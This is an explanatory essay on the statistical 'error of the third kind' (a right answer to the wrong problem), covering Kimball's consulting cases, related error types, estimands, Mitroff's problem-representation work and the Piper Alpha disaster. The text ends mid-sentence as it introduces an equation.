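# The error of the third kind and the validity of evaluations

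## What the error of the third kind is

An error of the third kind is a right answer to the wrong problem. Allyn Kimball, a statistician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gave the term this meaning in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (1957). He was writing about statisticians who advise other scientists. The scientist asks a question and the statistician answers it correctly, but the answer is of little use because the scientist needed to know something else. Engineers, health researchers and people who build benchmarks for AI models (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models) can make the same mistake.

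The name plays on two older terms from the theory of hypothesis testing, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson began developing in the late 1920s.

### Errors of the first and second kinds

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually the claim that some effect is zero. The researcher collects data and calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis were true. If that probability is below the significance level (α), a limit chosen in advance and usually set at 5 percent, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is an error of the first kind, or a false positive. Failing to reject a false one is an error of the second kind, or a false negative.

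Suppose a school district tries a reading program on 100 pupils and records how much each pupil's vocabulary test score rises beyond a normal year's growth. The null hypothesis is that the true average of these extra gains is zero. The gains have a standard deviation of 50 points, so the average over 100 pupils has a standard error (its typical distance from the true average) of 50/√100 = 5 points. At the 5 percent level, the district rejects the null hypothesis if the average gain is more than 9.8 points, or 1.96 standard errors, from zero. If the program does nothing, the district will still reject the null hypothesis in about 5 trials in 100. If the program adds 10 points, the district will miss this real effect in about 48 trials in 100.

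The district sets the first risk by choosing α and can reduce the second by testing more pupils. With 2,500 pupils, the standard error falls to 1 point, and the district would almost never miss a true gain of 10 points. Kimball observed that statistics students constantly hear about these two errors, but that probably nobody had told them about a third.

### Kimball's definition

Kimball defined the error of the third kind as "the error committed by giving the right answer to the wrong problem", a definition he called almost ludicrous. It excludes wrong answers to the wrong question, which he set aside to give the statistician the benefit of the doubt. It also excludes cases where two mistakes cancel, so that a faulty analysis of an irrelevant question happens to give the scientist what was needed. The error therefore involves only technically sound analyses. Kimball blamed it mainly on poor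 communication, with the researcher not explaining the whole problem and the statistician not asking about it.

To apply the idea outside consulting, it helps to distinguish the intended question, whose answer the decision depends on, from the answered question, which the analysis, test or benchmark settles. They often differ because people measure a proxy in place of the quantity that matters. Many of the things that matter are constructs, properties such as reading ability or reasoning ability that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from test results. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree, and reliable measurements can still be irrelevant to the intended question. For example, a pupil can get the same score on a vocabulary test every Monday, but the score may be a poor guide to whether she can follow a story.

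Suppose the school district in the earlier example wants to know whether the program helps children understand what they read, so the vocabulary test is a proxy for comprehension. Suppose also that the test uses the words that the program drills, so the true gain in vocabulary score is 10 points while the true gain in comprehension, on the same scale, is zero. The district tests 2,500 pupils and rejects the null hypothesis of no vocabulary gain. This result is neither a false positive nor a false negative, because the vocabulary gain is real and the district found it. The district then buys a program that does nothing for comprehension.

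### Why more data do not help

Let θ be the quantity that the decision needs, here the gain in comprehension, and let φ be the quantity that the study estimates, here the gain in vocabulary score. The study produces an estimate m from n pupils whose gains have variance σ². Assume that m is unbiased for φ, meaning that over many repetitions of the study it would average out at φ. The distance between the estimate and the number the district needs splits into two parts:

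m − θ = (m − φ) + (φ − θ)

Square both sides and average over repetitions. The cross term, 2(m − φ)(φ − θ), drops out because m − φ averages to zero. What is left is the mean squared error about θ:

E[(m − θ)²] = σ²/n + (φ − θ)²

The sample size n appears only in the first term. With 100 pupils the total is 25 + 100 = 125, and with 2,500 pupils it is 1 + 100 = 101. Testing 25 times as many pupils removes less than a fifth of the error, and no sample size can bring the total below 100.

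The larger study is worse in one respect, because its 95 percent confidence interval almost never includes the correct comprehension gain of zero. With 2,500 pupils the district's interval extends about 2 points either side of an estimate close to 10. With 100 pupils it extends 9.8 points either side, which is wide enough to include zero in about 48 trials out of 100. In those same trials the small study fails to detect the vocabulary gain. Statisticians normally try to prevent such false negatives, but here one would have kept the district from making the purchase.

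*Errors* (Mosteller and Elashoff), an encyclopedia article whose part on bias is by the statistician Frederick Mosteller, makes the same split. The gap between one study's result and the true value is the sum of bias and sampling error, and averaging over repetitions removes only the sampling error. The article's polling figures show how large bias can get. Before the United States entered the Second World War, pollsters asked Americans several versions of a question about aid to Britain within about six weeks. Between 56 and 78 percent approved of giving aid even at the risk of war. At much the same time, between 8 and 22 percent favored entering the war immediately. A poll of 1,000 people has a sampling margin of roughly 3 points, so for anyone measuring how "interventionist" the country was, the choice of question was a much larger source of error than the size of the sample.

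The polls also expose a weakness in the formula, which assumes that θ is a number. Mosteller and Elashoff treat the idea of a true value as delicate, and they find it vague for something as broad as interventionist attitude. The second term can't be computed if nobody can say exactly what θ is, even though the study may still be far from measuring what it was meant to measure.

Algebraically, φ − θ is a bias. But people usually look for bias after they have settled which quantity they want, by checking how they drew the sample or whether the instrument works. The district could check both and find nothing wrong, because its study estimates the vocabulary gain well. It could not find the problem in its 2,500 vocabulary scores. Someone would have to measure comprehension, or at least ask what the district wants the program for.

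The significance level does not account for errors of the third kind either. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) explains that the rate of false positives assumes an adequate null model, with random sampling error as the only influential source of error. A 5 percent significance level therefore stays at 5 percent even if the statistical model represents the experiment badly or the experiment represents the theory badly. The paper treats such failures as theoretical errors and classifies them as "Type III".

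### Other errors with the same name

Several people have used that label. The first seems to have been Florence Nightingale David, a colleague of Neyman and Pearson at University College London. At the end of a 1947 paper, she joked that critics might accuse her of an error "of the third kind", meaning that she had chosen the test to suit the sample. This is a real hazard, but it works by producing extra false positives. A researcher who runs five independent tests at the 5 percent level and reports the most favorable one will reject a true null hypothesis about 23 percent of the time.

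*A k-Sample Slippage Test for an Extreme Population* (Mosteller, 1948) presents a test for deciding whether one of k populations has slipped above the rest. The researcher finds the sample with the largest observation and counts how many of its observations, r, exceed every observation in all the other samples. If the populations are identical and the samples are large and equal in size, the chance of a count of r or more is about k^(1−r). Suppose a trial compares five brands of battery, and the three longest-lasting batteries are all brand C. If the brands were equal, the chance of any brand doing that well would be about 5^(−2), or 4 percent, so the researcher rejects the hypothesis that they are equal. Mosteller's third kind of error occurs if the brands do differ, so that rejecting was correct, but the best brand is D rather than C.

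With only two populations, naming the wrong one as the higher means getting the direction of the difference wrong. Henry Kaiser called this mistake an error of the third kind. East Carolina University's *Controlling Type III Errors* and other citations date his paper to 1960, though some reference works give 1966. Read strictly, a two-sided test only allows the conclusion that an effect is not zero, but in practice researchers also infer its direction from their sample. If the reading program helps slightly, but the district happens to sample pupils who did unusually badly, the district may correctly reject "no effect" and wrongly conclude that the program does harm.

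The probability of concluding the wrong direction is at most α/2. Suppose the true vocabulary gain is positive. The district would conclude that the program does harm only if it saw an average below −9.8 points. That would happen in 2.5 percent of trials if the true gain were exactly zero, and any positive gain makes it rarer. Replication Index's *Gelman’s Type-S Error* (2026) reaches the same figure by treating the two-sided test as two one-directional tests with 2.5 percent each. *The case for balanced hypothesis tests and equal-tailed confidence intervals* (2021) gives a more extreme example, in which a researcher takes a single observation from each of two groups and declares that the group with the higher observation has the higher mean. This researcher always finds a difference, so the false positive rate is 100 percent, but gets the direction wrong at most half the time. The α/2 bound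 depends on the two tails having equal probability, which they do not have in some tests.

Below that ceiling, the risk depends on the size of the effect. With 100 pupils and a true gain of 1 point, about 1.5 percent of the district's trials would give a significant result in the wrong direction and about 3.9 percent would give one in the right direction, so more than a quarter of the significant results would be in the wrong direction. With a true gain of 10 points, the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction drops to about 4 in 100,000.

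In *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019) calculated how often this error occurs in comparisons of search systems. They fitted statistical models to the scores of real systems, then simulated new search topics with the true difference between the systems fixed in advance. With 50 topics, a t-test and a true difference of 0.01 in average precision (a measure of search quality), the worse system scored significantly higher in 0.69 percent of comparisons. Only 9.47 percent of comparisons were significant, so the error affected 7.3 percent of the significant results. Many statisticians now call this error a Type S error (S for sign), after work by Andrew Gelman and Francis Tuerlinckx in 2000.

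In 1970 Leonard Marascuilo and Joel Levin proposed a "type IV" error, the incorrect interpretation of a correctly rejected hypothesis. They compared it to a physician who makes the right diagnosis but prescribes the wrong medicine. Later work also confuses the different senses of the third type. *Accounting for Errors When Using Systems Approaches* (Adams and Hester, 2013) introduces its third type with Mosteller's passage about picking the wrong population, but then defines it as solving the wrong problem precisely, which is a different error. *Beyond False Positives and Negatives* (Prajzner, 2025) credits Kimball with a fourth type that does not appear in Kimball's paper.

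A page from East Carolina University distinguishes the senses of the term and places Kimball's error outside hypothesis testing, but adds that one could call all null hypothesis testing an example of it. This criticism has some merit when the null hypothesis is an effect of exactly zero, which researchers often know to be false before they collect data. According to Replication Index, however, researchers use the test to learn the direction of an effect, which they often do not know. If so, the question the test answers is closer to the one researchers meant to ask than the textbook description of the test suggests.

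The probability of giving the right answer to the wrong problem has no ceiling like α/2. Kaiser's probability comes from chance in sampling. If the trial is repeated with new pupils, the result will sometimes have the opposite sign, and sampling theory gives the frequency. However often the district repeats its trial, it will still answer the vocabulary question. Ian Mitroff and Tom Featheringham later wrote of a probability of solving the wrong problem, but defining that probability does not give its value. Adams and Hester include such a probability in their own scheme and concede that it may be hard to estimate, whereas standard procedures give the probabilities of the first two kinds of error. Counting past cases would not produce a rate either because, as Kimball pointed out, the only errors of this kind that become known are the ones somebody has corrected. He thought that for each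 of those there must be many that nobody will ever hear about.

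## Kimball's cases from statistical consulting

Kimball took most of his four examples from his own consulting, mainly in biology, and would not rule out that some of the mistakes were his. In each example, a scientist brought a statistician a problem that looked like a textbook problem, and the statistician solved the textbook problem instead of the scientist's.

### The list of particle sizes

An engineer working on corrosion wanted to know the size distribution of some particles. He was willing to assume it was normal, so he only needed its mean and variance. His method could not detect particles smaller than 0.7, and he had heard of methods for samples cut off like this. He showed a busy statistician from another group 19 numbers. The two largest were 25.6 and 7.1, seven more ranged from 5.1 down to 1.8, and the last ten went from 1.6 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. The statistician gave him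 a reprint on truncated normal distributions, which are normal distributions with everything beyond some point removed, and both men were satisfied.

The numbers were diameters the engineer had chosen, not the sizes of 19 particles. A random sample would hardly include every tenth from 1.6 to 0.7 exactly once. The engineer had used the sedimentation method. He mixed the particles into a liquid and measured how the concentration near some depth fell as they sank. Larger particles sink faster, so after a given time all the particles above a certain diameter have dropped past that depth, and the fall in concentration gives their percentage. The engineer set the diameters by choosing when to take readings. He measured the percentages, which he left out of the list.

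He needed probit analysis, which fits a cumulative normal curve to percentages. Suppose 16 percent of the particles are smaller than 1 and 84 percent are smaller than 3. In a normal distribution those percentages fall one standard deviation below and above the mean, so the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. With more readings, the analyst fits a line through all of them. The lack of readings below 0.7 makes the estimates less precise but causes no other difficulty.

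The mistake surfaced because one of the engineer's statistics was far outside the range of a table in the reprint. He checked his arithmetic, then reluctantly went back. Kimball does not name the statistic, but the problem is visible in the engineer's list. If a normal distribution is cut off below some point, the standard deviation of the remaining values can't be larger than their average distance from that point. In the list, the standard deviation is 5.6 and the average distance from 0.7 is 2.8. Without the three largest numbers, the two figures would have been about 1.05 and 1.1. The method could then have given him a mean and a variance, and he would have had no reason to go back.

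### The corrected neutron doses

A geneticist wanted to compare how strongly gamma rays and neutrons cause mutations. He exposed two groups of organisms to graded doses and recorded the proportion of mutations at each dose. Earlier experiments had shown that this proportion rises linearly with dose, so he asked a newly qualified statistician to estimate the two slopes and test whether they differed. The gamma rays came from radioactive cobalt and were almost pure. The neutrons came from a cyclotron, and about 7 percent of that dose was gamma rays. The geneticist said he had "corrected" the neutron doses for this.

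He had simply reduced each neutron dose by 7 percent. But the organisms had received the full dose, and the mutations he counted included the ones that the gamma rays had caused. Let w be the full dose, b_n the effect of a unit of neutrons and b_γ the effect of a unit of gamma rays. The proportion of mutations in the neutron experiment is

u = a + b_n(0.93w) + b_γ(0.07w)

where a is the proportion without radiation. The corrected dose is v = 0.93w, so w = v/0.93. Substituting this gives

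u = a + [b_n + (0.07/0.93)b_γ]v

The statistician therefore estimated b_n + 0.075b_γ, when the geneticist wanted b_n.

How much this matters depends on the true slopes. Suppose a unit of gamma rays causes 100 mutations per million organisms. If a unit of neutrons causes 500, the statistician's slope is 507.5, which is only 1.5 percent too high. If neutrons also cause 100, his slope is 107.5, and a large enough experiment will find a significant difference between two equally harmful kinds of radiation. If neutrons cause 95, his slope is 102.5, and neutrons look more harmful than gamma rays although they are less harmful. The geneticist had asked whether the two are equally harmful, but the statistician tested whether neutrons are 92.5 percent as harmful as gamma rays, because the two slopes in his test are equal when b_n is 92.5 percent of b_γ.

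The statistician was otherwise careful. He checked that repeated runs at the same dose agreed before he pooled them, and he weighted the regression properly. Kimball does not record how the mistake came to light. The new analysis used the full doses and fitted both experiments together, which gave separate estimates of b_n and b_γ. Because the neutron estimate now depended on the gamma estimate, the significance test also had to allow for the correlation between them. The results were somewhat different. The statistician could have avoided the mistake by asking what the correction was, and Kimball thought consultants soon learn to question any correction that a client makes before handing over the data.

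### Advice by telephone

A researcher had calculated two correlation coefficients and wanted to test whether the true correlations were equal. He telephoned a statistician friend, who disliked long calls and quickly recommended the z-transformation. This replaces each correlation r with ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which is roughly normally distributed with variance 1/(N − 3) in a sample of size N. With two separate samples of that size, the difference between the transformed correlations has variance 2/(N − 3).

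The researcher had only one sample. He had measured three variables, A, B and C, in the same N observations, and he was comparing the correlation between A and C with the correlation between B and C. These estimates are not independent. If A and B rise and fall together, a chance fluctuation that raises one correlation will usually raise the other as well, so the difference between them varies less than the formula for separate samples implies. He needed a test that Harold Hotelling had published in 1940:

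t = (r_AC − r_BC) √[(N − 3)(1 + r_AB) / 2D]

Here D = 1 − r_AB² − r_AC² − r_BC² + 2r_AB r_AC r_BC, and the researcher compares t to Student's t distribution with N − 3 degrees of freedom.

The choice of test can change the conclusion. Suppose 103 observations give correlations of 0.6 between A and C, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.9 between A and B. The test for separate samples gives a difference of 1.02 standard errors, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 31 percent of the time. Hotelling's test gives t = 2.81, and a value at least that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The advice given by telephone would have led the researcher to miss a clear difference.

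The two men later attended the same seminar, where the researcher thanked his friend. As they talked, the statistician learned what the correlations were, admitted his mistake, and referred the researcher to Hotelling's paper. The researcher tried to take the blame, but Kimball thought both were at fault for not taking the time to find out what the other was doing. In the published discussion of David Hand's *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* (1994), the statistician Chris Chatfield still advised against answering questions by telephone. He had found it "a recipe for disaster", particularly because the consultant cannot see the data.

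### The second set of virus counts

Another geneticist was working with bacteriophage T4, a virus that infects bacteria. He wanted to know whether two recombination events, each involving a different genetic marker, occurred independently. He counted plaques, the clear spots where the virus has destroyed the bacteria, and sorted them into four types by whether neither event, only the first, only the second, or both had occurred. About 90 percent were the parental type, in which neither had occurred. He gave a young biometrician one full set of counts and mentioned a second set, about twice as large, that he thought would probably be of little use because he had not counted all four types.

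The biometrician ignored this remark and correctly tested the first set for independence. The geneticist found the result inconclusive and began to think about why he had collected the second set. Counting plaques was most of the work, and the parental ones provided little information about independence, so he had counted only the recombinants. He went back and asked whether the two sets could be combined. They could, and the combined test satisfied him that he had no reason to suspect a lack of independence.

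The geneticist was partly right about the second set, because that set alone could not have tested independence. Suppose the three recombinant types occur in the ratio 19:19:1. If the events are independent, each must have a probability of 5 percent, since 0.05 × 0.95 is 19 times 0.05 × 0.05. Any other ratio would also fit some pair of probabilities, so these counts alone cannot contradict independence. But the fitted probabilities imply that 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, of all plaques are parental, which can be checked against the first set.

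This case does not fit Kimball's definition well. Kimball called it an error of omission and said that in such cases the answer and the problem are often both right, but the answer is "not always the best right answer". The biometrician addressed the question the geneticist had asked, but used less information than he could have. In the formula for mean squared error, the second set of counts would reduce the sampling term σ²/n, while φ − θ was already zero. The case resembles the others only in its cause, which was that the statistician did not ask enough questions.

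### Kimball's diagnosis and remedy

Kimball listed several reasons why scientists do not explain the whole problem. They may think the statistician knows too little about the field, or that they know enough statistics to state the question themselves. Some have not worked out their own ideas yet, and others do not want to take up too much time. He still put most of the responsibility on the consultant, who can keep asking questions. He wrote that a statistician who makes an error of the third kind is as much at fault as a physician who accidentally gives a patient arsenic instead of aspirin.

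Hunter (1981), in *The Practice of Statistics*, cites Kimball and agrees that the first problem a client describes is often not the real one. Hunter suggests asking how the client collected the data, in what order, and whether the statistician can see the equipment working. The statistician should then explain the problem back to the client and ask for corrections. Hunter thinks the most important question at the outset is what the investigation's objective is. He once asked this of two investigators who had worked together for some time, and they found that they disagreed. They argued for 45 minutes while he listened, reached an agreement, and thanked him for his help.

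The investigators had no shared objective at the start of that meeting, so better communication would not have been enough. Donald Preece made a similar point in the discussion of Hand's paper. The client is usually a team or a committee whose members have different aims, so the statistician may have to help them decide which questions the study will leave unanswered.

Kimball proposed supervised practice as the remedy. He considered a compulsory internship and a licensing examination, like those for physicians, but was unsure this would work and said most people would consider it impracticable. He modeled his proposal on student teaching instead. Some departments already let students sit in on consultations, but the students said little, and some staff complained that clients were reluctant to talk in front of them. He wanted graduate schools to arrange placements with consulting groups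 in government and industry and require them for the degree.

The University of Wisconsin tried something less ambitious. From the early 1970s, its master's students received messy practical problems, wrote reports within a week, and defended them in an oral examination. Hunter reported favorable results, but one problem involved three ways of measuring areas under the curves from a gas chromatograph, and the students could not explain even roughly what the three methods were, because nobody had told them to find out. The statistician in the particle size case had the same gap in his knowledge. A later article, *Aspects of statistical consulting not taught by academia*, divides a consulting project into five steps and finds that typical university courses teach only the third, omitting the first two, in which a consultant would find out what the problem is.

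### Why nobody knows how common it is

Kimball expected some readers to find his examples unrealistic, and he answered that only corrected errors become known. Four known cases would imply about eight in total if half of all such errors come to light, and about 400 if only 1 in 100 does. Kimball had no estimate of that fraction. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing the number of consultations in which the error could have happened.

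The known cases are probably not typical either. Kimball explains how the mistake was discovered in three cases: one through an impossible statistic, another through a chance meeting and the third through a client's second thoughts. Nobody was checking whether the statistician had answered the right question. People are more likely to recheck an absurd number than a believable one, so any collection of corrected errors will contain too many that produced absurd numbers.

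Later authors have nevertheless made claims about how common such errors are. Hand began by claiming that much statistical analysis is misdirected. M. C. Fessey, one of the discussants, sympathized but said he did not know what sampling fraction justified the claim, and Hand's written reply did not supply one. According to *What are you trying to do?* (Lumley, 2015), Jeff Leek and Roger Peng argued in *Science* that misunderstanding the type of question is the most common mistake in data analysis. That may be true, but confirming it would require counting the cases that nobody has noticed.

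### Whether this is only bad consulting

The statistician could have prevented each of these mistakes by asking one more question. A skeptic could therefore say that Kimball was describing bad consulting, which does not need its own category alongside false positives and false negatives.

The skeptic is largely right about Kimball's own examples. Each statistician gave a reasonable answer to the problem as he understood it, but someone who knew all the facts could describe the four mistakes without using a third kind of error. *Interpretational errors in statistical causal inference* (Sarvet, Stensrud and Wen, 2023) divides an analysis into five steps: choosing the quantity to estimate, choosing a model, working out which feature of the data equals that quantity under the model (identification), choosing an estimator, and interpreting the result. It puts "right answer for the wrong question"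 at the first step, but the engineer and the first geneticist both named the quantity they wanted. The engineer's statistician then used a wrong model of how the numbers arose, and in the first geneticist's case the "correction" of the neutron doses led to a mistake in identification. The researcher on the telephone had the right quantity but got the wrong standard error, and the second geneticist got an imprecise test.

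Hand's examples are harder to explain this way, because the analysts can have all the facts and still reach opposite conclusions. In one, an English and a French researcher compare the fuel efficiency of two types of car, using two cars of each type. The type 1 cars travel 1 and 4 miles per gallon, and both type 2 cars travel 2. The English researcher averages miles per gallon, gets 2.5 for type 1 and 2 for type 2, and prefers type 1. The French researcher averages fuel used per distance, gets the metric equivalent of 0.625 gallons per mile for type 1 and 0.5 for type 2, and prefers type 2.

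Neither made an arithmetic mistake. If each car has to travel 100 miles, the two type 1 cars use 125 gallons in total and the type 2 cars use 100. If each car gets a ration of 100 gallons, the type 1 cars travel 500 miles in total and the type 2 cars travel 400. Hand thought that drivers usually need to cover a given distance, which favors the French calculation. One discussant called the numbers impossibly unreal, but the reversal also occurs with ordinary ones. Two cars that travel 20 and 40 miles per gallon have a better average than two that each travel 28, yet they use more fuel if all four cars drive the same distance.

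Another discussant, M. C. Jones, proposed the geometric mean, which leads to the same conclusion in either unit, here that the two types are equally efficient. Hand replied that this average merely answers a third question, which the researchers may not want to ask. His reply seems right to me only for purchases, where the relevant average depends on how the buyer will use the car.

The error of the third kind is a distinct way for a result to be wrong, even if the skeptic is right that a good consultant would have asked what the cars were for. Failing to ask is how the error comes about. Researchers also produce false positives through bad practice, such as running five tests and reporting the most favorable one, and a false positive is still a distinct kind of error. A buyer who drives a fixed distance every week and chooses by average miles per gallon may end up with the car that uses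 more fuel, and checking the measurements and arithmetic would not reveal why.

Real disputes can take this form. Significance magazine gives the example of the 1994 baseball strike, in which players and club owners disagreed about the average salary. They could get different figures from the same data if the players used the median and the owners used the mean. The mean multiplied by the number of players gives the total payroll, which an owner has to pay. The median shows what a player in the middle of the pay scale earns.

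### Stating the target first

If one question can have several sound answers, researchers can reduce the risk by saying exactly which quantity they want before they choose a method. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) argue in *What Is Your Estimand?* that every quantitative study should do this. They want authors to define the estimand, the quantity an analysis aims to estimate, in terms that exist outside any statistical model. "The coefficient on dose" would not qualify, because it has no meaning until someone has chosen a regression. The first geneticist could have written "the increase in the proportion of mutations per unit of neutrons, with no gamma rays present". Anyone comparing that sentence with the experiment would have seen that gamma rays were present.

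Consultants have found informal ways to do much the same thing. Tony Greenfield, another discussant of Hand's paper, asked clients to draft the final report, including the tables and graphs they expected, before writing the research protocol. Amstat News' *Type IV Errors* recommends that the client and the statistician discuss methods only after agreeing on the client's goals and on what the data will show if the client's hypotheses are correct.

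John Tukey, also in the discussion, agreed that statisticians should examine the client's questions more closely, but he thought it was hubris to assert that there is a single answer or that statisticians are ready to find it. He expected to fit several models and then look for the causes of any meaningful differences. That would work well for the cars, because calculating both averages would show that the question was ambiguous. Hand agreed that comparing analyses can help clarify a question, but pointed out that there are infinitely many possible analyses, so someone still has to decide which ones are relevant.

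Researchers can also state an estimand and then lose sight of it. Sarvet and colleagues describe a study of Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people with low incomes, in a state that had offered places by lottery. The study estimated Medicaid's effect on emergency department visits among people who would enroll only if the lottery selected them. The paper mentioned this group only in its statistical analysis section, so readers could easily take the result as the effect on low-income adults in general. Sarvet and colleagues call this identity slippage and place it at the interpretation step. They suspect it happens more often when researchers replace the quantity they care about with one that is easier to estimate.

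A written estimand lets reviewers check whether a paper's later claims match what it set out to estimate. Sarvet and colleagues found extensive evidence of mismatches when they reviewed applied papers in one area of causal inference. But reviewers cannot tell from the paper alone whether its authors chose the right quantity. The school district, for example, could have stated the average gain in vocabulary score as its estimand and still bought the wrong program.

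## Mitroff and Featheringham on choosing the wrong problem

Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, widened Kimball's definition of the error to cover choices like the school district's. They argued that a solution depends heavily on how people represent the problem. A problem representation is the description of a situation from which people work out a solution, and it sets the problem's boundary, relevant variables and goal.

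Mitroff and Featheringham defined the error in two ways. The first, close to Kimball's, is solving the wrong problem when one should have solved the right one. The second, which is wider, is choosing the wrong problem representation when one should have chosen the right one. Most of Kimball's scientists had a problem that the statistician could have discovered by asking, but the wider definition also covers cases where nobody has misunderstood. A client and a consultant can agree completely on a description that leaves out what matters, and so make the error before anyone starts calculating.

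*Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* (Kilmann and Mitroff, 1979) tells a story about a hotel whose guests complained of long waits for the elevators. An engineering consultant suggested faster or additional elevators, both very expensive. A consultant with a background in psychology thought the guests might be complaining because they had nothing to do while they waited, and suggested putting mirrors or display cases next to the elevators. The manager put up mirrors and the complaints stopped. The engineer had heard the manager correctly but assumed the problem was technical. Kilmann and Mitroff compare a problem definition to a whole decision tree, so an error of the third kind is like choosing the wrong tree, while errors of the first and second kinds are like choosing a bad branch.

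### Setting two representations against each other

Before the 1974 paper, Mitroff and Betz (1972) had already described an error of the third kind in *Dialectical Decision Theory* as solving the wrong decision problem, and they proposed to reduce it through structured debate. Ordinary decision theory analyzes a choice by comparing lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Mitroff and Betz wanted a theory of which decision problem to pose, with debate in the role that lotteries have in the ordinary theory. They thought debate was the only existing method that both made good use of conflicts over values and gave some minimal assurance that people had considered a wide enough range of problems.

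Mitroff and Bonoma (1978), in *Psychological Assumptions, Experimentation, and Real World Problems*, use an argument by Pierre Duhem, a historian of science, to justify debating the problem instead of collecting better data. Duhem argued that scientists always test a hypothesis together with many background assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that something in the set is false but not which part. Mitroff and Bonoma concluded that an experiment is only as strong as the researchers' ability to examine and challenge those assumptions.

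Their procedure starts with two parties who disagree. For each assumption one side makes, the participants write down a contrary assumption for the other side. Both sides then interpret the same data, which must be relevant to both views and open to more than one explanation. Each side draws its own conclusions, and a decision maker committed to neither view compares them. Mitroff and Bonoma expected this person to benefit most, since the debate will not change the minds of people who are already certain.

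Mitroff and Featheringham give the example of an official who runs a state mental health program. New community services are keeping 10 percent of expected admissions out of the hospitals, and they cost less per patient because they draw on community resources. But many of the patients relapse, and critics say the care is worse than in state facilities. The same data support expanding the services if the official assumes they are cheap and effective, but improving them or shutting them down if she assumes they are cheap but ineffective. Once she considers both assumptions, she can look for a fact that would distinguish between them, such as how often similar patients relapse after hospital treatment.

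The example also shows a weakness of debate, because both sides assume that the services are cheap. If the community is paying part of the bill, the program may only have moved the cost elsewhere, and neither side would raise that possibility. Mitroff and Bonoma point out that two contrary assumptions can both be false, so debate protects only against mistakes that a participant is willing to dispute.

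### Putting a probability on it

Mitroff and Featheringham proposed analyzing the probability of the error by varying the representation and seeing how the value of the outcome changes. A simplified version of the hotel story shows how this might work. Suppose new elevators cost $400,000 and would end the complaints whatever their cause. Mirrors cost $10,000 but work only if the guests are bored. If the waits are making guests late, the complaints will continue despite the mirrors, and the hotel will lose $1 million in bookings.

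If the manager thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the waits are making guests late, the expected cost of the mirrors is $10,000 + 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $210,000, so he should choose mirrors. At 50 percent, the expected cost of the mirrors is $510,000, so he should buy elevators. He should switch from mirrors to elevators when the chance reaches 39 percent.

The 20 percent is the manager's probability of choosing the wrong representation if he buys mirrors, assuming that boredom and lateness are the only possibilities. The guests might instead be complaining because the elevators keep skipping their floors. The number is also the manager's opinion. Mitroff and Bonoma describe a criterion that converts a decision maker's belief in one view into a probability that the other is false. They call the criterion "objective", but acknowledge that its values come from that person's feelings and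 beliefs. A 5 percent significance level, by contrast, does not depend on what the researcher believes.

Rather than refine his estimate, the manager would do better to put up the mirrors, count the complaints, and buy elevators only if the mirrors fail. Even with a 50 percent chance of failure, this plan has an expected cost of $10,000 + 0.5 × $400,000 = $210,000, ignoring any bookings lost during the trial. It works because mirrors are cheap and the manager can see the result quickly. Organizations often don't check their results. Kilmann and Mitroff cite an estimate that fewer than 10 percent of organizational development programs include any evaluation.

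### Whether the remedy works

Kilmann and Mitroff suggest that the hotel manager could have brought together 15 to 20 people, including engineers, psychologists, interior decorators and some of the waiting guests. People with the same background would form a group, and each group would define the problem. The groups would then challenge one another's assumptions, and one or two representatives from each would try to agree on a single definition. Kilmann and Mitroff consider this too expensive for simple problems with minor consequences. They also advise organizations to bring in consultants early, before anyone is committed to a definition.

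They say the approach has proved effective in consulting, but they give no figures. A year earlier, Mitroff and Bonoma had described the field and laboratory studies of dialectical inquiry as preliminary. *Problem Formulation in Planning and Design* reports an experiment on a related technique, in which people broaden a problem statement by considering the problem's purpose. The technique may have helped people generate ideas, particularly on problems outside their own expertise. Simply telling people that problem formulation is important had little measurable effect, which suggests that teaching people about the error may not be enough to prevent it. But the experiment measured idea generation, which doesn't show whether people were solving the right problem.

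### The Piper Alpha platform

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. In *A New Approach to Risk*, Bea, Mitroff and colleagues (2009) use the disaster as a leading example of an error of the third kind. Robert Bea had investigated it about two decades earlier. Engineers had studied the platform intensively before the disaster and made technical improvements, but these did not help at all. The investigators reported that 80 percent or more of the causes were human, organizational or institutional.

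Some of those causes were not on the platform. Piper Alpha was a hub for other platforms. After the first explosions, people on connected platforms noticed a drop in pipeline pressure. They were also being pushed to catch up on production, so they increased the flow to Piper Alpha, which made the fire worse. An analysis limited to Piper Alpha's own equipment could be correct in every detail and still omit this.

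The intended question was how likely the platform was to fail and how much harm would follow, but the engineers modeled only technical failures. Bea and colleagues say that across several disasters, including the Columbia space shuttle and the New Orleans levees, such models understated the likelihood of failure and its consequences by a factor of 10 or more each. Expected risk is likelihood times consequences, so it was too low by a factor of at least 100. For example, a model might predict a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $100 million, an expected loss of $100,000 a year. If the chance is really 1 in 100 and the loss $1 billion, the expected loss is $10 million a year.

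The paper does not derive these factors, and they do not follow from the 80 percent figure. Suppose 100 platforms fail, and 80 of the failures come entirely from causes that the model leaves out. The model would predict 20 failures, which is too low by a factor of 5. For a factor of 10, it would have to miss 90. "80 percent or more" could mean 90 percent, but the figure refers to causes, and one disaster can have several. If four of the five causes of an accident were organizational and one was technical, a technical model might still have predicted the accident.

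The claim about likelihood is testable, but not from a handful of disasters, because researchers picked those cases for having failed. They would also need to count the platforms that operated safely. If each platform has a predicted 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, 500 platforms should have about 5 failures in ten years. If the true chance is ten times higher, there should be about 50, a difference too large to put down to chance. In this case, an error of the third kind would show up in ordinary records, because the engineers' estimate and the figure the owners need are both failure rates, which people can check by counting failures.

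### The equations

Bea and colleagues also claim that the error can be quantified in the same way as the first two kinds. They call technical factors intrinsic (I) and human, organizational and social factors extrinsic (E). F_I is a failure due to intrinsic factors and F_E is one due to extrinsic factors. The probability that the system fails is

P(F) = P(F_I ∪ F_E)

which means the probability that at least one of the two occurs. They expand this as

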